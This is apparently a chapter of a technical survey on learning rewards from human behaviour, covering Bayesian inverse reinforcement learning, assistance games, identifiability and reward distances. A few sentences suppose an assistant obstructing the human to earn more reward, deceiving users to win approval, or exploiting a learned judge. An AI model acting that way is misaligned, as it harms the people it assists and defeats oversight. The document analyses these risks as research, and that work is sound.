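The theorem claims more than its proof supports. Ramachandran and Amir measure a policy's loss in every state, combine these losses with any p-norm, and say that the mean reward gives the best policy for all p. The proof covers p = 1, which adds the losses up. If only the largest loss in any state counts, the result can fail. Suppose two rewards are equally likely:

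| State and action | Loss under reward 1 | Loss under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State A, action a | 1 | 0 |
| State A, action b | 0 | 1.1 |
| State B, action c | 0 | 1 |
| State B, action d | 1.1 | 0 |

Choosing a and c maximises the mean reward, and the largest loss is 1 whichever reward is true. Choosing b and c gives a largest loss of 0 under reward 1 and 1.1 under reward 2, an average of 0.55.

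The average also depends on the scale of each candidate reward, which an optimal demonstrator's choices don't reveal. Multiplying the rival candidate by 10 leaves its optimal policies unchanged, but the mean rewards become 5.5 for "stop" and 3.5 for "finish". Going and finishing is then worth 3.15, so the learner stops. A prior over rewards therefore has to specify the scale of each candidate as well as its probability.

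### What a question is worth

Averaging the two Q* values for "go" gave 1.305, which is 0.18 more than the learner can achieve by acting on the mean reward. The higher figure would be correct if arriving in s1 revealed x. The agent would then finish if x = 2, and otherwise go back and stop, which is worth 0.9 from s1:

0.5 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.305

Averaging Q* thus assumes that the reward will become known in time for the next decision. (Researchers who study partially observed problems call this the QMDP approximation.)

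An answer before the first move is worth more, because the agent no longer risks a wasted trip to s1. With the answer, the agent earns 1.8 if x = 2 and 1 if x = 0.5, an average of 1.4. Without it, the agent gets 1.125, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.275.

The value of a free answer depends on the agent's belief. Let p be the probability that x = 2. Going and finishing is worth 0.45 + 1.35p, so the agent goes if p is above about 0.41. A free answer is worth 0.8p below that threshold and 0.55 × (1 − p) above it. Its value is highest at the threshold, about 0.33, because the agent is indifferent between stopping and going there. It falls to about 0.03 at p = 0.95.

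Unreliable answers are worth less, and sometimes nothing. If the person is right 80% of the time, the agent goes after hearing "2" and stops after hearing "0.5", for an average of 1.265. If the person is right only 55% of the time, even the answer "0.5" leaves p at 0.45, so the agent goes whatever it hears and the answer has no value. A fully reliable answer can also be useless. If x could be either 2 or 3,000, the agent knows little about the reward, but it should go and finish in both cases.

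### Planning over beliefs

To handle questions, demonstrations and reward readings together, one can index the candidate rewards by a parameter θ and treat θ as a part of the state that never changes and that the agent cannot see. This turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent chooses actions without seeing the full state. The agent can plan with its belief b in place of θ:

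Q*(s, b, a) = Σ over θ of b(θ) · R̄_θ(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′, o of P(s′, o | s, b, a) · max over a′ of Q*(s′, b′, a′)

Here o is whatever evidence arrives during the step, such as an answer or a reward reading, and b′ is the belief after updating on o by Bayes' rule. The contraction proof works as before, so this function exists and is unique for γ below 1.

The two earlier calculations are the extreme cases of this equation. If evidence never depends on θ, b′ always equals b and the equation becomes the ordinary one for the mean reward. If the first step reveals θ, the equation gives the average of the Q* values. In general, Q* over beliefs lies between these two values, because an agent can ignore evidence and cannot do better than one that knows θ.

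Suppose the agent can ask about x only in s0, and the answer takes one step to arrive. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, minus any penalty for asking, and going is still worth 1.125. An agent that averages Q* values going at 1.305 instead, so it goes even if there is no penalty for asking. It assigns no value to the answer because averaging Q* assumes that the agent will know the reward after one step anyway.

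Demonstrations rarely show when to ask for information, because a demonstrator who already has it has no reason to ask. An agent that copies such a demonstrator may never gather the information it needs. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) therefore infers a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations together with a prior on the cost of exploratory behaviour that the demonstrations leave out.

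### Assistance games

So far the person has been a source of evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the person a second player, in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. The game is a tuple (S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P0, γ):

- S is the set of world states, and A_H and A_R are the actions of the human and the robot.
- T gives the chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
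- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
- P0 is the joint distribution of the first state and θ, which both players know.
- γ is the discount factor.

At the start, only the human sees θ, but both players then observe every state and action. The robot's goal is fixed: to maximise reward for the human, whatever θ turns out to be. If the human wants coffee, the robot should learn to fetch it but shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Because the players share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, even though neither activity has its own reward.

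Games in which both players have private information are usually very hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, so one can imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

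*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's belief also depends on the human's whole policy, because an action is evidence only relative to what the human would have done under other values of θ. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person who values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ makes two items, then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot's prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, the robot's mean for θ after seeing two staples is 1/4. If the person makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3, that mean is 1/6.

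The example also shows why an expert demonstration can be poor teaching. Suppose θ = 0.49. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 1/2 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that expects expert behaviour infers that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each gives a higher total whenever 51 exceeds 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The average gain over the uniform prior is small, about 0.27 on a total of 69, because θ seldom falls near the middle of that range.

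In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn rewards, a robot that used inverse reinforcement learning also had lower regret after demonstrations designed to be informative than after expert demonstrations. It learned most when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour.

### Acting while learning

The paperclip example has a learning phase followed by a phase in which the robot acts alone. Much reward learning has this structure, first fitting R_hat and then optimising it. In a general assistance game, the agent uses a single policy to choose both what to do and what to find out, so it can make progress before it knows the whole reward.

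Suppose the person who knows x is available only after one step, and can then answer wherever the agent is, with no loss of reward. An agent that learns first waits a step and gets 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. One that optimises the mean reward and ignores the later answer gets 1.125. The best plan is to go to s1 immediately and ask there, which yields 1.305. An agent that plans this way also skips questions that cannot affect its actions, whereas a separate learning phase aimed at an accurate reward estimate would work to distinguish 2 from 3,000.

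Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* gives another reason to combine the two. A room that people have lived in already reflects what they want, so a robot can learn from an intact vase that it shouldn't break vases. But a robot that optimises only the reward inferred from the room will tend to leave everything as it is. In Shah's model, the robot treats this inference as a prior and updates it through later interaction with the person.

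### Building houses with a hidden blueprint

If the human's policy is fixed, the robot's best response is the solution to a single-agent POMDP, a result that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits to Shah and colleagues (2020). Earlier experiments had around ten or fewer possible rewards, whereas *AssistanceZero* uses an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

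They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. It had to learn to guess the house and to act on its guesses at the same time. Early guesses are mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the human's next action and, for each location, how likely each type of block is, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan. The table gives results with a simulated human on houses absent from the training data:

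| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant rewards the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game, because the assistant could earn more reward by keeping the human from building.

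Human players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate that expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When a player removed one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the other misplaced blocks. The imitation model was a weak baseline in one respect, because its recordings of the expert covered only nine episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

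They suggest training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the conversation completed it. An assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because its reward would depend on completing the task rather than on the user's approval. But the judge would still be a learned reward, so the assistant could learn to exploit its errors.

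### When the human doesn't see everything

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both players see the world state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) gives each player separate observations. Both players can then have private information, and the games become computationally equivalent to two-player decentralised POMDPs, losing the exponential reduction in complexity that comes from θ being the only private information.

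*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a special case in which an assistant can leave a decision to a human who may switch it off. A variant of the running example shows why missing observations matter in this case. Suppose the assistant sees that the way to s1 is open and considers x = 2 and x = 0.5 equally likely. The human knows x but cannot see the way, and she believes it is blocked half the time, in which case going earns nothing. If she could see that the way is open, leaving the choice to her would be worth 1.4. Because she can't, she values going at 0.9 at most and always stops, so the assistant does better by acting alone, which is worth 1.125. She can avoid this loss by treating the assistant's request to decide as a sign that the way is open, provided the assistant asks only when it is.

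Limited communication causes problems even in a one-step game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study such a game repeated T times. In each round the human sees a preference, which may have changed, and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds. They prove a hardness result for guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best joint reward. The same fraction appears in covering problems, which this game resembles. A human with three actions can send at most three messages, so if there are ten possible preferences, the pair must choose three responses that together serve all ten as well as possible. In a version where the players share a string of random bits, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach a near-optimal regret of order √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero as T grows.

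### Objections

A Bayesian learner can never assign a positive probability to a reward that its prior rules out. Suppose the learner in the running example considers only x = 0.5 and x = 1, and watches a demonstrator with x = 2 and β = 1. It becomes certain that x = 1, which fits the demonstrator's behavior better than x = 0.5, and stops in s0, earning 1 instead of 1.8. It also won't give up any reward to ask a question, because stopping is the best action under both candidates. It could still notice that something is wrong, since the demonstrator goes 69% of the time and would be expected to go 48% of the time if x were 1. Broader priors reduce this risk, and Shah's use of the state of the world gives them some basis in evidence, but somebody still has to choose the set of candidates.

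*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection: being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. It accepts that assistance games improve on standard inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent defers to correction instead of pursuing a fixed target. A designer can answer part of the objection by enlarging Θ. Laidlaw and colleagues let θ stand for any information that encodes the goal, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. But each θ must still assign one number to each step, so the model can't represent preferences that no reward can express.

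An assistant with a wrong model of the human can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a robot helping people who were still learning what they liked. With the right model of the learner, the robot improved results for all four suboptimal types, but a robot that assumed people already knew their preferences could do worse than no robot. The usual noisy-optimal model was also inaccurate in Minecraft. A simulated player trained on the reward, with some randomness, finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues' model, which combined imitation of recorded players with planning, finished 44%.

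Another reply is to have the robot infer the human's fallibility too. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the hidden type covers both a person's tastes and how rationally they choose. The robot then has more to infer from the same data, and the model assumes that both players know how types lead to choices. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids inferring a reward, on the grounds that slight errors in it can lead to directly harmful behaviour. Its assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, meaning their influence over what happens next. In the running example, such an assistant would keep both routes open without learning which one the person prefers.

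Even a correct model of the human doesn't ensure coordination. Treating an optimal pair of policies as the solution assumes that the players agreed on it in advance, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that nobody can program the human. If several pairs are optimal, each player may follow a policy from a different pair.

Computing time is the remaining difficulty. The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but many actions, because the coordinator chooses among all rules that map θ to a human action. With 20 candidates for θ and two human actions, there are 2^20 such rules, about a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows θ to find her action for each candidate separately, which takes 40 evaluations here. The method remains exact,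 removes an exponential factor from the computing time, and also works for humans who aren't fully rational. AssistanceZero handles far larger problems, but its neural network doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampler is fast if rewards shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They argue that this condition is not restrictive because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But the demonstrator's choices depend on β times the reward, so smaller rewards with the same β imply a more erratic demonstrator.

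Posterior sampling is a way to act under uncertainty that takes less computation. The agent draws one reward from its posterior, acts for an episode as if that reward were true, and updates on what it observes. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, applies this to people's comparisons of trajectories, also sampling the transition probabilities and modelling how competent each rater is. The thesis proves bounds on the expected regret of the policy the method finally recommends. In that setting, feedback arrives without the agent having to plan for it. In the running example, however, a posterior sampler would never ask about x, because it treats its sampled reward as certain and so expects to gain nothing from the answer.

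## Whether the remaining uncertainty about the reward matters

A learner that cannot tell whether "finish" gives 2 or 3,000 can still act well, because the agent should go and then finish in either case. Skalse and colleagues base a general test on this idea. Let f be the data model, and let g map each reward to the correct answer for some task, such as its set of optimal policies. The data suffice for the task if, for any two rewards R1 and R2,

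f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

The learner can then use any reward that fits the data and get the same answer as it would from R_true.

Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the task. A demonstration of the optimal policy is enough to find an optimal policy, but not to rank all policies. Rewards of 2 and 3 for "finish" produce the same demonstration but, as an earlier example showed, rank some policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal demonstrations leave the ranking undetermined in every process except those with one state and two actions. Even finding an optimal policy requires the earlier assumption that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, the zero reward would fit every demonstration.

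### Ordering data sources and tasks

Data sources and tasks are both functions of the reward, so the same relation can compare them. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g when the implication holds. This means that f leaves no more ambiguity than g if both are data sources, and that f suffices for g if g is a task.

Anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f. If Q* is too ambiguous for some task, so are the optimal policies and the choice frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, since both can be computed from Q*. This ordering by ambiguity is only partial, because two sources can each contain information that the other lacks, as Q* and exact trajectory returns do. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either does alone.

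Skalse and Abate show that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A source is therefore enough for ranking policies if it determines the reward up to these three transformations.

The table applies these results to the main data sources, assuming the learner knows τ, γ and β when it learns. The last two columns concern a reward that the learner uses in a changed process, where the transition probabilities are new but allow the same steps as the old ones.

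| Data | Best policy, same process | Ranking of policies, same process | Best policy, new probabilities | Best policy, new γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising demonstrations | yes | yes | no | no |
| All optimal actions in every state | yes | no | no | no |
| Noisy comparisons of partial returns, any fragments | yes | yes | yes | yes |
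| Noisy comparisons of returns, complete trajectories from the start | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Error-free comparisons of partial returns, any fragments | not always | not always | not always | not always |

For complete trajectories, "best policy" means best from the start, since the data contain no evidence about states the agent cannot reach. Error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy even in the original process, as in the earlier gamble with a prize of 11 or 9.

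### Using the reward in a new environment

Engineers often learn a reward in a simulator and use it in the real world, where actions have slightly different effects. Of the two rewards discussed earlier, one gives 11 or −10 depending on the outcome, and the other always gives 0.5. Both average 0.5 when the outcomes are equally likely. If the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the first averages 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, while the second still averages 0.5. An agent that could instead take a guaranteed reward of 3 should now gamble under the first reward and take the 3 under the second.

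Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. For any reward R, any two sets of transition probabilities τ1 and τ2, and any table of numbers L(s, a), there is a reward R′ that has the same averages over next states as R under τ1, but whose average under τ2 is L(s, a) for every state and action where τ1 and τ2 differ. Data that leave successor redistribution undetermined therefore do not constrain the average rewards of those actions under τ2.

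The proof uses only linear algebra. For each state and action, the old average reward and the desired new one give two linear equations for the rewards of the possible next states. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so some list of rewards satisfies both equations. For the two-outcome action, rewards of −167 and 168 average 0.5 when the outcomes are equally likely and −100 when their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

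A small change in the probabilities requires more extreme rewards. If the probabilities move only to 0.51 and 0.49, an average of −100 requires rewards of −5,024.5 and 5,025.5. A learner that knows every reward is between −20 and 20 can rule these out, and the shift then changes any average by at most 0.4. The theorem holds for even the smallest change in τ because it puts no limit on the size of the rewards.

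The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If R_true depends only on the state and action, changing τ does not affect it, and a learner that knows Q* can recover it exactly and use it anywhere. Demonstrations still leave shaping undetermined, and averaging can make otherwise harmless shaping harmful. An earlier analyst wrongly assumed that ending the run gives 0, and recovered rewards of 0.8 for "go" and −1.1 for "back". These are the true rewards shaped with Φ(s0) = 1 and Φ(s1) = 2. If "go" now sometimes leaves the agent in s0, correct shaping gives −0.1 for that outcome and 0.8 for reaching s1. The analyst's reward gives 0.8 in both cases, so it is no longer a shaped version of the true reward.

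Comparisons of partial returns avoid the problem because people judge the outcomes that occurred, not their average. This favours comparisons over demonstrations when the environment will change, if people judge by partial return. If they judge by regret, their answers transfer no better than Boltzmann-rational demonstrations.

Shaping also fails to transfer to a new discount factor. If a reward is shaped with γ1 and the agent plans with γ2, the shaping terms do not fully cancel, and the agent receives an extra (γ1 − γ2) · Φ(s′) each time it arrives in s′. In the running example, a potential of −100 in s1 gives −90 for "go", 102 for "finish" and 100 for "back", and leaves "stop" at 1. At γ = 0.9, going and finishing is worth 1.8, as it is under the true reward. At γ = 0.89, it is worth −90 + 0.89 × 102 = 0.78, so the agent stops, although going and finishing is worth 1.78 under the true reward.

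Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close, as long as some action affects where the agent goes next. Here too, a small change in γ has a large effect only if the potentials are large.

### How much the agent could lose

The test gives only a yes or a no. Data fail it if one candidate reward recommends a different policy, even if the difference in value is tiny. Lazzati and Metelli therefore measure what is at stake. They describe a task by a set of possible choices x and a loss L(R, x), which is what x would lose if R were the true reward. When the task is planning, x is a policy and the loss is its regret. Their robust choice minimises

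max over R in the feasible set of L(R, x)

This maximum at the robust choice is the loss that remains, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, the learner needs more feedback. Most existing methods instead optimise an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, without estimating the possible loss.

Suppose the feasible set in the running example contains only the true reward and the rival candidate:

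| Policy | Value, true reward | Value, rival | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Go, then finish | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Go with probability 0.593, then finish | 1.474 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.326 |

An agent that maximises its worst-case value stops, while one that minimises its worst-case regret randomises between going and stopping. If it goes with probability p, its regret is 0.8 × (1 − p) under the true reward and 0.55p under the rival. Its worst-case regret is lowest when p is about 0.593, where both regrets are about 0.326, because any other p makes one of them larger.

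Neither agent needs a prior, but the remaining regret of 0.326 equals the highest value that a free answer about x had for the Bayesian learner. Learning the truth before the first move is therefore worth at most 0.326 to any Bayesian learner with these two candidates.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the advantage over a yes-or-no test with three actions. One candidate reward gives them 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. No action is best under both, so the data fail the test, but always taking the first action loses at most Δ. They say that mixing the first two actions equally is even better, but for small Δ it is worse, because the mixture loses 0.5 under the first candidate. The minimax choice takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and the second otherwise, and loses Δ/(1 + Δ) under either candidate. At Δ = 0.1, it takes the first action 91% of the time and loses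 0.09.

They also say that requiring zero remaining loss recovers the test of Skalse and colleagues, but this requirement is easier to satisfy because the candidate rewards need only share one optimal policy. If the feasible set contains R_true and the zero reward, the policy of going and finishing has no regret under either, although the two rewards have different sets of optimal policies.

The approach needs a limit on the size of rewards, such as the range from 0 to 1 that Lazzati and Metelli use. Without a limit, multiplying a reward that fits an optimal demonstration by any positive number gives another reward that fits, and multiplies the regret by the same number. The worst-case regret would then always be zero or infinite.

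If the task is to output a reward, the robust answer may not fit the data. With the two candidates above and Euclidean distance as the loss, the robust answer for "finish" is 1.25, halfway between 2 and 0.5. An agent that optimises this reward always goes, so its worst-case regret is 0.55 instead of 0.326. So a reward chosen to be close to all candidates may not be the best one to act on.

### An algorithm for one kind of task

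No single algorithm finds the robust choice for every task. Lazzati and Metelli solve the case in which the learner has to report how much better one policy is than another under the hidden reward. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, accepts three kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations that fall short of the optimum by at most a stated amount;
- error-free comparisons of trajectories;
- error-free comparisons of policies, such as a person's judgement of which of two drivers drives better after watching videos of both.

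Every constraint is convex, so the algorithm can search the feasible set for the smallest and largest possible difference between the two policies. It reports the midpoint of this interval, and the remaining loss is half the interval's width. In the running example, going and finishing is better than stopping by 0.8 under the true reward but worse by 0.55 under the rival. The robust estimate of the difference is therefore 0.125, with an error of at most 0.675.

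In practice the learner has to estimate the policies and some of the transition probabilities from samples. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's error exceeds the remaining loss by at most ε and the algorithm estimates this loss to within ε. For a process with S states, A actions and H steps, the number of trajectories needed per policy grows at most like S · A · H⁵/(ε²ξ²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The computing time is also polynomial.

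Here ξ is a margin by which at least one reward must satisfy every constraint. No policy can outperform an exactly optimal demonstrator, so no reward can satisfy the constraint for such a demonstrator by a positive margin. The guarantee therefore covers only demonstrators who are allowed to be somewhat suboptimal.

In a small experiment, a driver on a three-lane road passes balls, squares and triangles, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a simulated person called Alice. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. Using six pieces of feedback and exact knowledge of the policies and transitions, Rob-ReL bounded this value between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by 1.64. The actual error was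 0.19, but the interval includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

To evaluate a learned reward without committing to one task, researchers need a general measure of its distance from R_true. Euclidean distance is a poor choice because doubling a reward can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks all policies. Negating a very small reward moves it only slightly but reverses the ranking.

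EPIC (Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, first replaces each reward with a standard version that doesn't change under shaping:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The states S and S′ and the action A are random draws from fixed distributions. The terms in the expectation cancel any γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added to R. EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, and so doesn't change the distance.

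EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, and its averages can include steps that cannot happen. Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) that do use them. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Apply a linear map that removes shaping and successor redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

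One suitable map for the first step fixes any policy π and replaces the reward with

E over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

This is the advantage of the action over following π. The optimal advantage would also remove shaping and redistribution, but it isn't linear in the reward, because the optimal policy changes with the reward.

In the running example, let π be the policy that stops in s0 and finishes in s1. Under the true reward, "go" has an advantage of 0.8 and "back" has −1.1, while π's own actions have 0. Under the rival reward, "go" has −0.55 and "back" has 0.4. If we treat each reward's advantages as a vector and scale it to length 1, half the Euclidean distance between the two vectors is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

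| Reward compared with the true one | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 2.24 | 0 |
| Shaped with Φ(s1) = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0 |
| "Finish" gives 3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Rival candidate | 1.5 | 0.99 |

Skalse and Abate prove two guarantees for every STARC distance d. Suppose somebody switches from policy π1 to π2 because R2 rates π2 at least as highly. The loss under R1 is then at most

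U · (max J_R1 − min J_R1) · d(R1, R2)

for some constant U that doesn't depend on the rewards or policies. They call this property soundness. Completeness is the reverse: some such switch loses at least a constant L times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of values under R1.

EPIC also has an upper bound on regret, but a distance that ignores τ cannot be both sound and complete. A distance with both properties is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. For the pair with outcomes 11 or −10 and 0.5 for both, that distance must be zero at even odds and positive at odds that change the ranking, but EPIC gives the same number in both cases. Wulfe and colleagues later proposed DARD, which uses some information about τ, but they did not prove a regret bound for it.

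Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so the choice among STARC distances matters little in theory, though the constants can matter in practice. If "finish" gives 3, stopping is as good as a lottery with a 37% chance of finishing and a 63% chance of looping. Under the true reward this lottery is worth 0.67, so choosing it over stopping loses 0.33, or 19% of the range from 0 to 1.8. That percentage is about 7 times the STARC distance of 0.026, so U must be at least 7 here.

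STARC also measures how badly rewards transfer. When some action affects the next state, two rewards that fit the data can be at distance 1 from each other in a changed process. This can happen under any other transition probabilities if the data leave successor redistribution undetermined, and under a new discount factor if they leave shaping undetermined. In the original process, all rewards that fit Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising demonstrations are at distance 0 from each other.

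### When the data model is wrong

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the reward produced the data. When the learner assumes that a function f maps rewards to data but the demonstrator follows a different function g, Skalse and Abate call f robust to the mistake if every R_hat with f(R_hat) = g(R_true) is equivalent to R_true. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, the same ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate also require that f would determine the reward up to this equivalence if it were correct, and that f can produce any data that g produces.

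Such a model f tolerates g exactly when the demonstrator always behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. The simplest case is a wrong β, which changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the ranking stays the same. When only the ranking matters, this is the only kind of error that the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models tolerate.

If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the demonstrator can depart much more from the Boltzmann-rational model. The demonstrator must take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, with equal frequencies if several are best. For example, a demonstrator might choose "go" over "stop" 60% of the time and "finish" over "back" 90% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers advantages of −0.41 for "stop" and −2.20 for "back", when the true ones are −0.8 and −0.38. The learner is wrong about which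 mistake is worse, but it still chooses "go" and "finish", which are the optimal actions.

An entropy-maximising demonstrator can violate this condition. At β = 1, it usually moves from s0 to s1 but, as before, goes back from s1 more often than it finishes. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational infers that going back is better than finishing, so the learner loops forever and earns nothing.

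The assumption that the demonstrator takes exactly the optimal actions tolerates no errors. Skalse and Abate explain that a model can tolerate an error only if the data contain information the task doesn't need, such as the scale of the reward. The set of optimal actions contains only what is needed to find the optimal policies. They also prove that if the demonstrator's behaviour is insufficient for a learner that models it correctly, no incorrect model of that behaviour is safe either.

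### Wrong discount factors, dynamics and frequencies

None of the three standard demonstrator models is robust to any error in the discount factor γ or the transition function τ. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the learned reward R_hat and the true reward R_true. Their result for τ applies to every model that leaves successor redistribution undetermined, and their result for γ to every model that leaves shaping undetermined.

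Suppose the demonstrator discounts at γ2, the learner wrongly assumes γ1, and the learned reward is evaluated at γ3. If γ3 differs from γ2, two true rewards at distance 1 under γ3 can produce the same demonstrations, so the learned reward must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. If γ3 equals γ2, it differs from γ1, and the rewards that fit the demonstrations under the learner's model can be at distance 1 from each other.

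This is a worst case over all rewards, including extreme ones like the shaped reward of −90 and 102, and it concerns the learned reward, not the policy the learner first computes from it. A learner that plans in the same environment with its mistaken γ will choose the demonstrator's best actions, because it picked a reward that makes them optimal for that γ. If rewards are bounded and the two discount factors are close, those actions are also nearly optimal under the true reward with the mistaken γ. The danger is greater when someone uses the learned reward with different discounting or in a different environment.

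Small errors in the observed choice frequencies can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate show that a model is robust to such errors exactly when distant rewards always produce clearly different policies. A model lacks this property if its policy varies continuously with the reward, because all rewards close to zero then produce almost the same behaviour. If all true rewards are 1,000 times smaller and β = 1, the demonstrator finishes in s1 50.01% of the time. If their signs are also reversed, this falls to 49.95%, and an observer would need an enormous sample to detect the difference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such small rewards are unlikely and suggest requiring rewards to have a minimum size.

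How serious these problems are for human data is still an empirical question. People often discount in ways that no constant γ describes, and they take account of risk, so the standard models are certainly wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, which rule out a guarantee but don't predict the typical error.

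Learning the model of behaviour from data is hard. Shah and colleagues tried learning it separately from the reward and had significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann studied learning both at once from the same behaviour. They proved that if the learner prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model, some degenerate combinations will always look as good as the right one.
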